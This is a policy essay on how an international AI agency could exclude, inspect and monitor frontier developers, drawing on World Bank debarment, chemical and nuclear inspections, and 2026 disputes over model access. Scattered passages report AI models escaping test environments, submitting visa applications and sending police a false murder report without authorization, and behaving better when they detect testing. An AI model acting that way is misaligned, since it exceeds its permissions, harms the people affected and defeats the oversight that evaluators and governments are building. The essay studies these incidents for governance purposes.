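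The accused were challenging wiretaps, so the judgment does not decide whether a company could sue over a debarment, but it makes such a challenge harder. Gowling WLG's *World Bank immunity upheld by Supreme Court of Canada* (2016) warned that people who face charges after a Bank investigation are unlikely to see its details, which could stop them from showing that it was unfair. In early 2017 an Ontario judge threw out the wiretap evidence anyway, and the remaining defendants were acquitted. SNC-Lavalin stayed debarred because it had agreed to the settlement.

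Immunity also varies between countries. In 2019 the US Supreme Court held that the general American statute gives international organizations only the same limited immunity as foreign governments. The Bank could exclude a Canadian company without Canada's help, but it needed a Canadian law to keep its files out of court. An AI agency that excluded developers would therefore need its founders to settle its immunity in advance, through similar national laws.

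### Does debarment deter misconduct?

The Bank wants debarment to keep dishonest companies away from its money and to deter companies from corruption. It clearly does the first, but there is much less evidence that it deters, because nobody can count the bribes that companies decided not to pay. The number of debarments is also a poor measure of deterrence, since it could rise because of more corruption or better investigation.

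Conditional release gives companies a reason to reform, but many have not regained eligibility. By June 2025, 39 percent of the respondents that the Sanctions Board had ever sanctioned had regained it, according to Mayer Brown. Some of the rest were still serving their minimum periods, and others may have decided that Bank contracts were not worth the cost of a compliance program.

Critics say small companies receive most of the sanctions. The Bank's lists do not include company sizes, but many of the names from 2025 look like local suppliers, including an electrical firm in St. Lucia and an information technology company in Afghanistan. By contrast, the Indian consulting subsidiary of IQVIA, a large American health-data company, settled for 18 months of conditional non-debarment and $200,000 in restitution. Its misconduct may have been less serious, but large companies can more easily afford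 lawyers and compliance staff, who help them earn a lighter sanction. The Bank responds that decision-makers may consider a company's capacity when setting conditions for release. It has also built a free online platform for compliance training.

A second complaint is that no outside court reviews the Bank's decisions. The Sanctions Board's decisions are final, and it reconsiders them only rarely, for example if decisive new evidence appears. Since 2023 the Suspension and Debarment Officer has also been able to withhold evidence that might endanger a witness, as long as the company can still defend itself meaningfully. Hogan Lovells' *World Bank Group updates sanctions framework for first time* suggests that the Bank would defend this on the grounds that its proceedings are administrative rather than criminal and its decision-makers are independent.

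The record partly supports that defense, since the Board does clear companies, as it did in 2025. Respondents have less success at the first stage. Of the 195 explanations that companies and individuals sent the officer between fiscal years 2007 and 2025, 40 led to a lighter sanction and four ended the case. Half of the 850 respondents sanctioned in that period never contested the officer's decision. Many were probably guilty, but others may have found an appeal too expensive.

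Companies can also try to evade debarment by moving their business into a new company. In 2017 the Sanctions Board observed that the Bank's procedures did not define a successor. The 2023 revision does, covering any company that continues a significant part of a sanctioned company's operations, according to Hogan Lovells. The alleged successor has only 15 days to object, but can then appeal to the Board. The rule still depends on investigators noticing the connection, which is difficult if the owners conceal their role by using other people.

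### What an AI agency could withhold

An AI agency could use the same method on American developers even if the United States did not join, as long as it controlled something they wanted. Because exclusion does not require seizing property, a state-owned developer could not avoid it by claiming sovereign immunity. The World Bank has already sanctioned state-owned companies. Mayer Brown described one, an Asian highway enterprise, that regained its eligibility in June 2025 after more than a decade.

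It is unclear whether exclusion would hurt AI developers. Press reports put the annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in the tens of billions of dollars, but those figures are unaudited, and some project a short period of sales over a full year. Under purely illustrative assumptions, a developer with $40 billion in revenue might lose roughly the following.

| What the developer loses | Assumption | Lost revenue per year | Share of revenue |
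|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing power | It already has its own supply | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Access to evaluations | Customers do not ask for the results | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| One government's contracts | $200 million in a year, the maximum value of each Pentagon award in 2025 | $0.2 billion | 0.5 percent |
| All member governments' contracts | They supply 5 percent of revenue | $2 billion | 5 percent |
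| A safety certificate | Customers who supply 20 percent of revenue require it | $8 billion | 20 percent |

Losing access to shared computing power would hurt universities and small developers, which often cannot afford enough chips, but would barely affect the largest developers. An agency that relied on this penalty would face the same complaint as the World Bank, because the penalty would fall mostly on those with the least money.

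Withholding evaluations could even be counterproductive, because the agency should want to test the models of a developer that has just had a serious accident. The agency could instead keep testing the models but refuse to certify them, so that the developer would lose customers but still be scrutinized.

Governments could make exclusion from public procurement a stronger penalty by following the development banks' 2010 agreement and jointly excluding the same developer. Losing one government's business is probably not a strong enough penalty, since Anthropic was still releasing new models months after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. A joint exclusion would cost the developer more revenue, but each government would have to give up tools its own officials use, and some would be tempted to opt out.

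A certificate could have the largest effect because it would also influence private customers. Hospitals and banks might require one before buying a model, and insurers might charge more to cover a company that used an uncertified model. If the developer in the table lost its certificate for three years, the World Bank's baseline debarment period, it would lose $24 billion, assuming its revenue would otherwise stay constant. By comparison, a single fine of 3 percent of its turnover, the European Commission's usual limit, would be $1.2 billion.

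That estimate favors the agency, though, because it assumes that customers insist on the certificate even when an uncertified model is better or cheaper, and that they can switch to a certified one. A government that needs a bridge can usually choose among many engineering companies, but a bank that needs a frontier model has only a few suppliers. If two of them lost their certificates at once, customers might press the agency to restore them. The exclusion would also have to cover models the developer sells through other companies, since a hospital could otherwise buy the same model from a cloud provider.

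Conditional non-debarment may therefore suit frontier developers better than immediate exclusion. After an incident like the Medicare breach, the agency could let a developer keep its certificate for 18 months while an independent monitor checked how it contained its agents, including in internal tests. Customers would not have to switch suppliers right away, and the developer would lose the certificate if it failed the monitor's checks. If the danger were serious and continuing, the agency would still need a government that could order the developer to stop.

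## Companies reporting to the agency and being inspected by it

An agency needs to know how a developer behaves, whether it can withdraw the developer's certificate or only certifies states. It could find out in three ways. The developer's government could collect the information and pass it on. The government could let the agency receive reports directly from the developer or send inspectors. Or the developer could volunteer the information without a government order.

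### Inspecting a chemical plant

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare chemical plants and international inspectors check some of them. For example, an American ink manufacturer that used 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year would be open to routine inspection, because it would exceed the 10-tonne threshold for such plants. If the OPCW, the agency that carries out the convention, selected the plant, its inspectors would compare it with what the US government had declared. The 1998 US law implementing the convention provides for warrants, an FBI escort, limits on samples and research data, and compensation for leaked trade secrets.

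If another member state suspects a violation, a challenge inspection can start within 12 hours of notification (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). The OPCW then judges whether the United States is complying. It cannot fine the manufacturer, but an American court can.

The OPCW also has limited power over its members. Wasil recounts that it suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 over violations of the Convention, but Russia supported Syria and the UN Security Council imposed no stricter penalty.

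For a similar visit to a frontier developer, national law would also have to require developers to preserve their training logs even when no inspection has been announced. A developer could delete the logs of a training run in minutes, whereas an ink manufacturer could hardly remove a production line in 12 hours.

### Visiting facilities to judge a state

IAEA inspectors also visit individual plants, but they do so mainly to decide whether a state is keeping its promises. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how the agency compares three sources of information about each country, and reaches a conclusion roughly once a year:

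- **What the state reports.** This includes an itemized list of the nuclear material at each facility, with its type, quantity, form and location.
- **What the IAEA collects itself.** Most of this comes from inspections.
- **Everything else.** This includes news reports, scientific papers, social media and what other states volunteer. Software searches for relevant items and updates the IAEA's database twice a day, and an analyst responsible for each country checks the entries.

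If the inspectors count less uranium than the plant declared, the IAEA has to find out whether someone diverted some of it. Comparing sources also helps find facilities that a state never declared. Whistleblowers, not routine inspections, exposed Iran's secret nuclear program, according to Wasil, and the IAEA then sent inspectors who found a violation.

Krawec compared 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible equivalents for AI. A public database of news, patents and chip shipments looked the most feasible, since independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. A confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data center looked much less feasible, because it would need a central body with the power to demand it.

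An annual conclusion about a country would not be enough for AI, though. The United States could have an excellent law and a competent regulator in the same year that one developer let its agents escape. The agency would need to reach a finding about that developer, probably within days.

### Monitoring at a government's request

Trager and colleagues' proposal is mainly about certifying states, but it includes an optional service for monitoring companies. A government that lacks technical staff could ask the International AI Organization to check whether developers under its jurisdiction meet the standards. The government would impose any penalties.

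Trager and colleagues expect this to save money. The government would not have to build its own monitoring agency, retrain staff whenever standards changed, or protect as much sensitive data from hackers. The organization could spread these costs over many countries, and might also spend less on certifying a government whose developers it already monitored.

An outside inspector is also more credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its work to inspecting elevators and pointed out that people might trust an inspection sign less if it said the owner had done the inspection. A government could use the agency's inspections to show its trading partners that it was not being lenient with its own companies.

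The service would suit the United Arab Emirates, which is acquiring large data centers faster than it could train a regulator to understand what happens inside them. But the UAE would have to act on what the organization found. Trager and colleagues would count a state as fully compliant only if the monitoring was credibly connected to the state's own enforcement, so that the state dealt with violations promptly.

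The main problem is that the service might cover many small developers but few of the most advanced ones. Countries would have to ask for it, and Trager and colleagues expect large industrial states such as the United States and China to build their own regulators instead. They suggest that other countries could make trade in chips or AI products conditional on accepting company-level monitoring. This would bring in more developers, but they concede that it would be controversial and might make the organization's ordinary certificate less attractive. It would also make consent less voluntary, because a country that depends on imported chips could hardly refuse.

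### What companies disclose voluntarily

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, launched a reporting framework in February 2025 for developers that follow the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process. Developers answer a standard questionnaire on topics such as how they assess risks and secure their models, and the OECD publishes the answers. At the launch, companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged to take part. Readers can compare the answers, but no inspector visits the companies to check them.

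In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord, pledging to use independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions.

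Anthropic's most extensive arrangement is with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the narrower task of reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

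OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November, with METR and three other research organizations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Three of the arrangements at the two companies compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | On-site staff for six weeks |
| Task | Assess the company's risks | Find out whether models covertly undermine their developers' control | Review OpenAI's own tests of model behavior |
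| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has not approved |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavorable | Transluce plans to give its views to OpenAI and the public |

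The details come from CNA, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before the conversation gets far. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

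Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from interviews with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so, which at least lets readers see where evidence is missing. But employees who know that the company will review their statements may not volunteer much. Mowshowitz welcomed the program and thought OpenAI had chosen well, but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's pledge and that Goodfire's part looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

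Evaluators can also run out of time. According to Mother Jones, the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as "significantly worse" than that of human researchers. An agency that sent inspectors to a developer for two days a year would probably learn less about the developer's models than METR can with a desk in the building.

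Another difficulty is that evaluators can have financial ties to the companies they evaluate. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer while doing other significant business with it. An international agency could address this by collecting fees from all developers and assigning the evaluators itself.

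The September pledges give the public more information than the Hiroshima questionnaire does, because outsiders see some of the evidence. But either company can end its program, and a developer with more to hide can choose not to start one. A national law could keep most of the arrangements but make them mandatory, requiring each developer to admit a team from the agency on terms that the law sets.

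### Incident registries

A developer could also report its accidents to the agency. In an October 2026 letter, scientists called for an international body that would record every containment failure, meaning an incident in which a model gets out of its test environment. Developers would have to report these incidents, and the body would eventually make them public. The letter had 463 signatories from 34 countries, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. The signatories also wanted developers to start by "air gapping" models with hacking skills, which means keeping them physically or logically separate from outside networks.

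The signatories argued that voluntary industry commitments are not enough, CNA reported. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has attributed the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures rather than to existential risks from AI. His view might be a reason to doubt some of the scientists' wider fears, but it is a weak argument against a registry, because engineers learn from failures too.

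The public may know about only a small share of the incidents that have happened. In a lawsuit, California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court may not accept that number. A registry with a clear definition of an incident would make such a number easier to check.

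In the US, President Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Five days later it announced that AI developers must report security incidents, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. A series of incidents at Anthropic prompted the announcement. One of the company's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. An AI system had also sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a murder, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

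The task force described reporting as a national security duty and "not optional", but specified no penalties. Its head, Jay Clayton, said on 17 October that it was still working out the reporting process and considering mandatory requirements, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). It has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. The announcement therefore looks more like a strong demand than a legal duty, although a developer that wants government contracts might treat it as binding.

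The scientists' registry and the American demand differ mainly in who would receive the information:

| | Scientists' proposal | US task force |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Organizations that have a containment failure | AI companies |
| Who receives the report | An international body, and later the public | The US government and those affected |
| When | Not specified | Immediately |
| Penalty for silence | Not specified | Not specified |

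An international registry would have been more useful to Australia. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach at least 29 days before it emailed the Australian agency. If it had reported at once to an international body that passed on the warning the same day, Australia could have used those 29 days to fix the portal. The American demand might achieve the same if "those affected" includes foreign governments, but the task force has mostly spoken about American victims.

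Neither system helps until the developer notices the incident. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only in a later review, and Anthropic seems to have discovered the visa applications in late September, four months after the first one. A duty to report immediately could discourage developers from searching their logs. The agency should therefore require regular searches as well as prompt reports, and check that the searches happen. The Super Intelligence Force may take a similar approach. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said the government would not just wait for companies to say they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

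### Would inspectors spread secrets?

Many governments would object that inspections could spread the technology they are supposed to control. The argument has four steps:

1. Inspectors can judge whether a model is safe only if they learn how the developer built it.
2. An international agency would employ people from rival countries.
3. Some of them would pass on what they learned, or hackers would steal it from the agency.
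4. International inspections would therefore help other countries and companies build equally dangerous models.

Trager and colleagues think that if an international body inspected the most advanced developers, it would probably leak algorithms, data preparation methods, or training settings. They add that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. They propose that national regulators inspect advanced developers instead and act as a "firewall" between the developers and the international organization.

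However, the first step is too general. How much inspectors need to see depends on what they are checking.

**Computing use.** An inspector who wants to know whether a developer is hiding a large training run needs a list of chips and records of when they were running. Take a data center with 20,000 chips, each of which can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips average 40 percent of that speed over 90 days, the data center performs:

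20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations

Suppose the developer declares 2 × 10²⁵ operations for training and 3 × 10²⁵ for serving customers. The remaining 1.2 × 10²⁵ exceeds the European Union's threshold for extra duties, so the inspector should ask what it was for. The explanation may be innocent, such as many small experiments. The IAEA does a similar calculation with uranium. The inspector doesn't need to see the model or its code, but even the number of chips is commercially sensitive.

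To check whether a thief could copy a model or an AI agent could escape, inspectors need to see who has access to the model, how the networks connect, and what the monitoring systems record. They do not need to know the training methods. But their report would list the weaknesses they found, which hackers could exploit, so the agency would have to protect it carefully, at least until the developer had fixed them.

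Inspecting **model behavior** requires the most intrusive access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before then, as in the Hugging Face attack, and the danger depends partly on the developer's own controls. A model may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. Evaluators therefore want checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), training data, and records of how employees use the model, and the secrecy objection to such access is strong.

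One reply to the objection is managed access, in which the developer lets inspectors in but keeps certain things hidden and has to satisfy them in some other way. METR's staff, for example, have wide access at Anthropic but cannot see the model's architecture. A developer could also run tests on its own computers while the inspectors watched, so that no copy of the model left the building.

The inspectors would still have to choose which checkpoints to test, or the developer could show them only the safest ones. For example, a training run might have 200 checkpoints, 10 of which behave dangerously. If the inspectors test 20 at random, and their test always recognizes dangerous behavior, they have about a 66 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10. If they test 40, the chance rises to about 90 percent. An inspection can therefore still be useful when access is limited, but limiting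 the number of tests can leave a large chance of missing every dangerous checkpoint.

Managed access works less well when the hidden item is the source of the danger. A person familiar with evaluators' past dealings with developers told Reuters that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging risk, CNA reported. If METR suspected that a model's architecture made its reasoning impossible to monitor, it would need Anthropic to show it the architecture or find another way to answer the question.

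The other reply is to require inspectors to keep information confidential. After inspectors discovered hidden nuclear sites in Iraq in the 1990s, the IAEA began to use information from national intelligence services. To reassure those services, it had staff sign nondisclosure agreements, limited sensitive files to a few people, punished breaches and improved its security. Research that Trager and colleagues cite found that governments then shared more information. An AI agency could copy these measures.

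Confidentiality procedures would probably protect some secrets better than others. An inspector would struggle to carry away a model's weights unnoticed, but could remember a new algorithm. Trager and colleagues give the example of an advance that makes training ten times more efficient. If an expert could explain the idea in a few sentences, a nondisclosure agreement would be a weak safeguard, especially if the inspector's own government wanted the information. Trager and colleagues conclude that procedures like the IAEA's would help but would not fully solve the problem.

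The national firewall avoids this risk, but the agency would then have to trust the regulator's account of its own developers. Governments can also be wary of sharing with allies. According to The Business Times, the Trump administration asked developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute early access to new models, then withdrew the request in October.

The agency could divide the work according to how sensitive it is. Its own inspectors could count chips and check security at every developer. A small team of evaluators, approved by both the agency and the home state, could assess model behavior at the developer's offices. The team would tell the agency its conclusions and which questions it could not answer, but not how the developer had trained the model. A home state could still block good candidates, so the agency would need the right to publish how many the state had rejected.

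## Why states shield their leading AI companies from outside oversight

A national champion is a company whose success a government treats as a national interest, even if the state owns none of it. The United States treats its main AI developers this way, as France does Mistral. Governments have several reasons for refusing to let international inspectors into such a company. Some would apply to any foreign inspector, but others would matter much less if the agency excluded military work from its inspections or checked rival countries' companies just as strictly.

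The best-documented example is the US government's control over access to American models in 2026. Favoritism does not fully explain it, because one of the companies involved was Anthropic, whose models President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defense. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to give any foreigner access to either model, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company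 had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claimed that every model the company tested, including several older and weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders can check the claim fairly easily, since many of those models were on sale.

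Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explained that one of the two powers Lutnick cited deals with diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But his license requirement covered every foreigner in the world. The department had also advised companies since 2009 that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

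On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments.

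Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release. At a hearing in July, a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global (2026) reported. A developer can therefore decline to take part in the framework, but it risks restrictions on its models if it does.

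Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models before their release, a minister told the House of Lords (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but British users still lost access to them. The Dutch government received no warning of the shutdown and acknowledged that Europe had no model of comparable quality (Aerdts, *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*, 2026).

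### Britain's AI Security Institute and Mythos 5.1

The UK's AISI, founded in 2023, tests models before release by agreement with their developers. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reported that this was a first for an Anthropic model and that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

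Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported the same. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request.

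The evidence for these claims varies:

| Claim | Who confirmed it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, in a letter to a parliamentary committee | Anthropic's reason |
| The White House asked both companies to wait | A senior US official to Politico and a British official to Bloomberg, both unnamed | The date and wording of the request |
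| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Nobody | Whether the request came before the release |
| The United States reversed the request | Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, in a speech on 12 October | The terms, and how long they will last |

These details come from Mint, Business Standard, NDTV Profit and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment on the request. The Business Times reports that neither company nor Trump's spokespeople immediately responded to Reuters when the Telegraph's report of the reversal appeared.

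The request may therefore not have kept any model from AISI. De Zoete wrote that no organization outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic had not singled out the institute. According to tbreak, Anthropic's announcement said it was coordinating wider access with the US government, which would also fit its June commitments. Anthropic gave the older Mythos 5 to the EU's cybersecurity agency in early September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, so it had not cut off foreign agencies completely.

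The US official told Politico that American review had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Only weeks earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the official may have meant that the United States reviews models first, not that Britain is excluded. But testing second could still make AISI's tests much less useful, because a developer may release a model before the results are ready.

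The American reviewers also have less money. The Commerce Department's testing center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and had no permanent leader in November, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. Other US agencies may test models too, but AISI would have been waiting partly for this much smaller center.

At least one company has continued to give AISI access. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that on 1 December AISI published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had let it run with the safeguards disabled. That does not establish that AISI had the model before release, or that Anthropic has resumed early access. Outsiders cannot easily find out either, because the British government does not give a "running commentary" on which models it tests, as Narayan told a member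 of parliament in January (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The dispute suggests that voluntary access requires permission from the developer and, in practice, from its home state. No public evidence indicates that the White House's request was legally binding, but Anthropic had lost its two newest models to an export-control letter in June and would have had good reason to take the request seriously. Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

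In June a peer asked the British government to give AISI a legal power to delay or block launches in Britain. That power would help with a product like Fable 5, which Anthropic sells there, but it would not have got AISI a copy of Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model in Britain and a US export ban could have made it illegal to hand over.

### Six reasons to refuse

The simplest reason is commercial. Inspections can delay a developer's releases and reveal how it works, which hurts its home economy. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US vice president JD Vance complained that foreign governments were considering putting more pressure on American technology companies, and said America "cannot and will not accept that". The commercial objection is strong against rules that apply only to American companies, but weaker against rules that also cover Chinese ones, since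 those would slow down both.

Governments also want the models for their armed forces and intelligence services. On 30 June, the day the controls on Anthropic ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, Sobhan reported. If he is right, the United States would be unlikely to let foreign officials examine such a model freely. Exempting military work, the usual answer, is difficult when the same model writes advertising copy and breaks into networks. In AISI's December tests, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated company's research network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168.

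A related fear is espionage, which concerns who might copy or misuse the model. Lutnick's June letter is the strongest official statement of this fear, because he was willing to cut off every foreigner's access to keep two models from hostile intelligence services. Safeguards on what inspectors can see would partly address it. The fear explains the request about AISI less well, since Britain is one of the United States' closest intelligence partners.

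That request fits better with a wish to control who gets access, and when. Asked why, the senior US official told Politico, "Because they're American companies", and added that the administration wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. This makes some sense, because the first government to get a model that finds unknown software flaws can fix its own systems before anyone else learns of the flaws, or use the flaws against others. An ally has the same reason to want early access, so the two governments' interests conflict even if they trust each other. European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch".

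Domestic politics matters too. In a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, Trump declared that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". While fighting California's rules, he would find it hard to accept similar ones from an international agency. But four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if they slow development, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

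Wiblin favors strong regulation but is not optimistic about getting it past this president. After the November elections the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Joining a treaty would be harder still, because the Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present and the president can then decline to ratify.

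Finally, some officials object in principle to an authority that voters cannot remove. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejects "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". This is a serious objection to an agency that can fine companies or stop training runs. It applies less to one that only inspects and reports, because elected governments would still decide what to do with the findings.

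The US government's conduct also weakens the objection. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed Lutnick's letter, and the government did not publish the order or its reasons at the time, according to Just Security.

Officials gave few explanations, so it is hard to know how much each reason counted in 2026. The reasons still matter to an agency's founders because some are easier to address than others. Founders could answer the commercial objection by covering all major developers, and the espionage objection by limiting what inspectors see. They probably could not satisfy a government that wants to decide for itself who gets each model first.

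### Positions in December 2026

The United States still rejects worldwide regulation, which Trump dismissed in September as a "globalist scheme". It relies instead on the June executive order, the threat of export controls, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI said its November agreements with four outside assessors support its commitments under the accord, ITPro reported. OpenAI chose all four, and none is a foreign government's institute.

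Britain wants more international coordination on AI. In April its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, planned to work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "single set of global principles and standards". According to the Greek news site Enikos, he also promised to put AI at the center of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies. By October his government was preparing to call for international regulation, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

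The G20 is a good place to look for common principles because the United States and China are both members. But it has no inspectors, and it works by consensus, so Britain would need American and Chinese agreement even for a statement. Britain has no frontier developer of OpenAI's size to offer for inspection, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. That makes international oversight easier for Britain to support, but it also gives British ministers less to offer in negotiations.

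China sounds more open to an international institution that governs AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported United Nations talks on creating one, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. But China also emphasizes respect for national sovereignty and equal rights to develop AI, and neither proposal offered foreign inspectors access to Chinese developers.

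China has less control over the testing of finished models, because companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many models' weights. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's testing center evaluated several DeepSeek models without needing China's permission. But the center could not examine DeepSeek's unreleased models, training records or internal security. An agency that tested only downloadable models would be able to examine more of China's models than of America's, and would miss the riskiest stage of development in both countries.

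### When states accepted inspection

Some people conclude from all this that powerful states will never let outsiders oversee their leading companies, but they have done so before.

American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention even though it would bring international inspectors into their plants. Their trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised the negotiators and helped arrange trial inspections. Its members sold ordinary chemicals rather than weapons, and the Convention restricted trade in some of those chemicals with countries that did not join. The association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. In April 1997 the Senate approved the Convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

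The United States also gave up little military power, because in 1985 Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American chemical stockpile. And the limits that Congress wrote into the 1998 implementing act gave the government a way to resist unwanted inspections.

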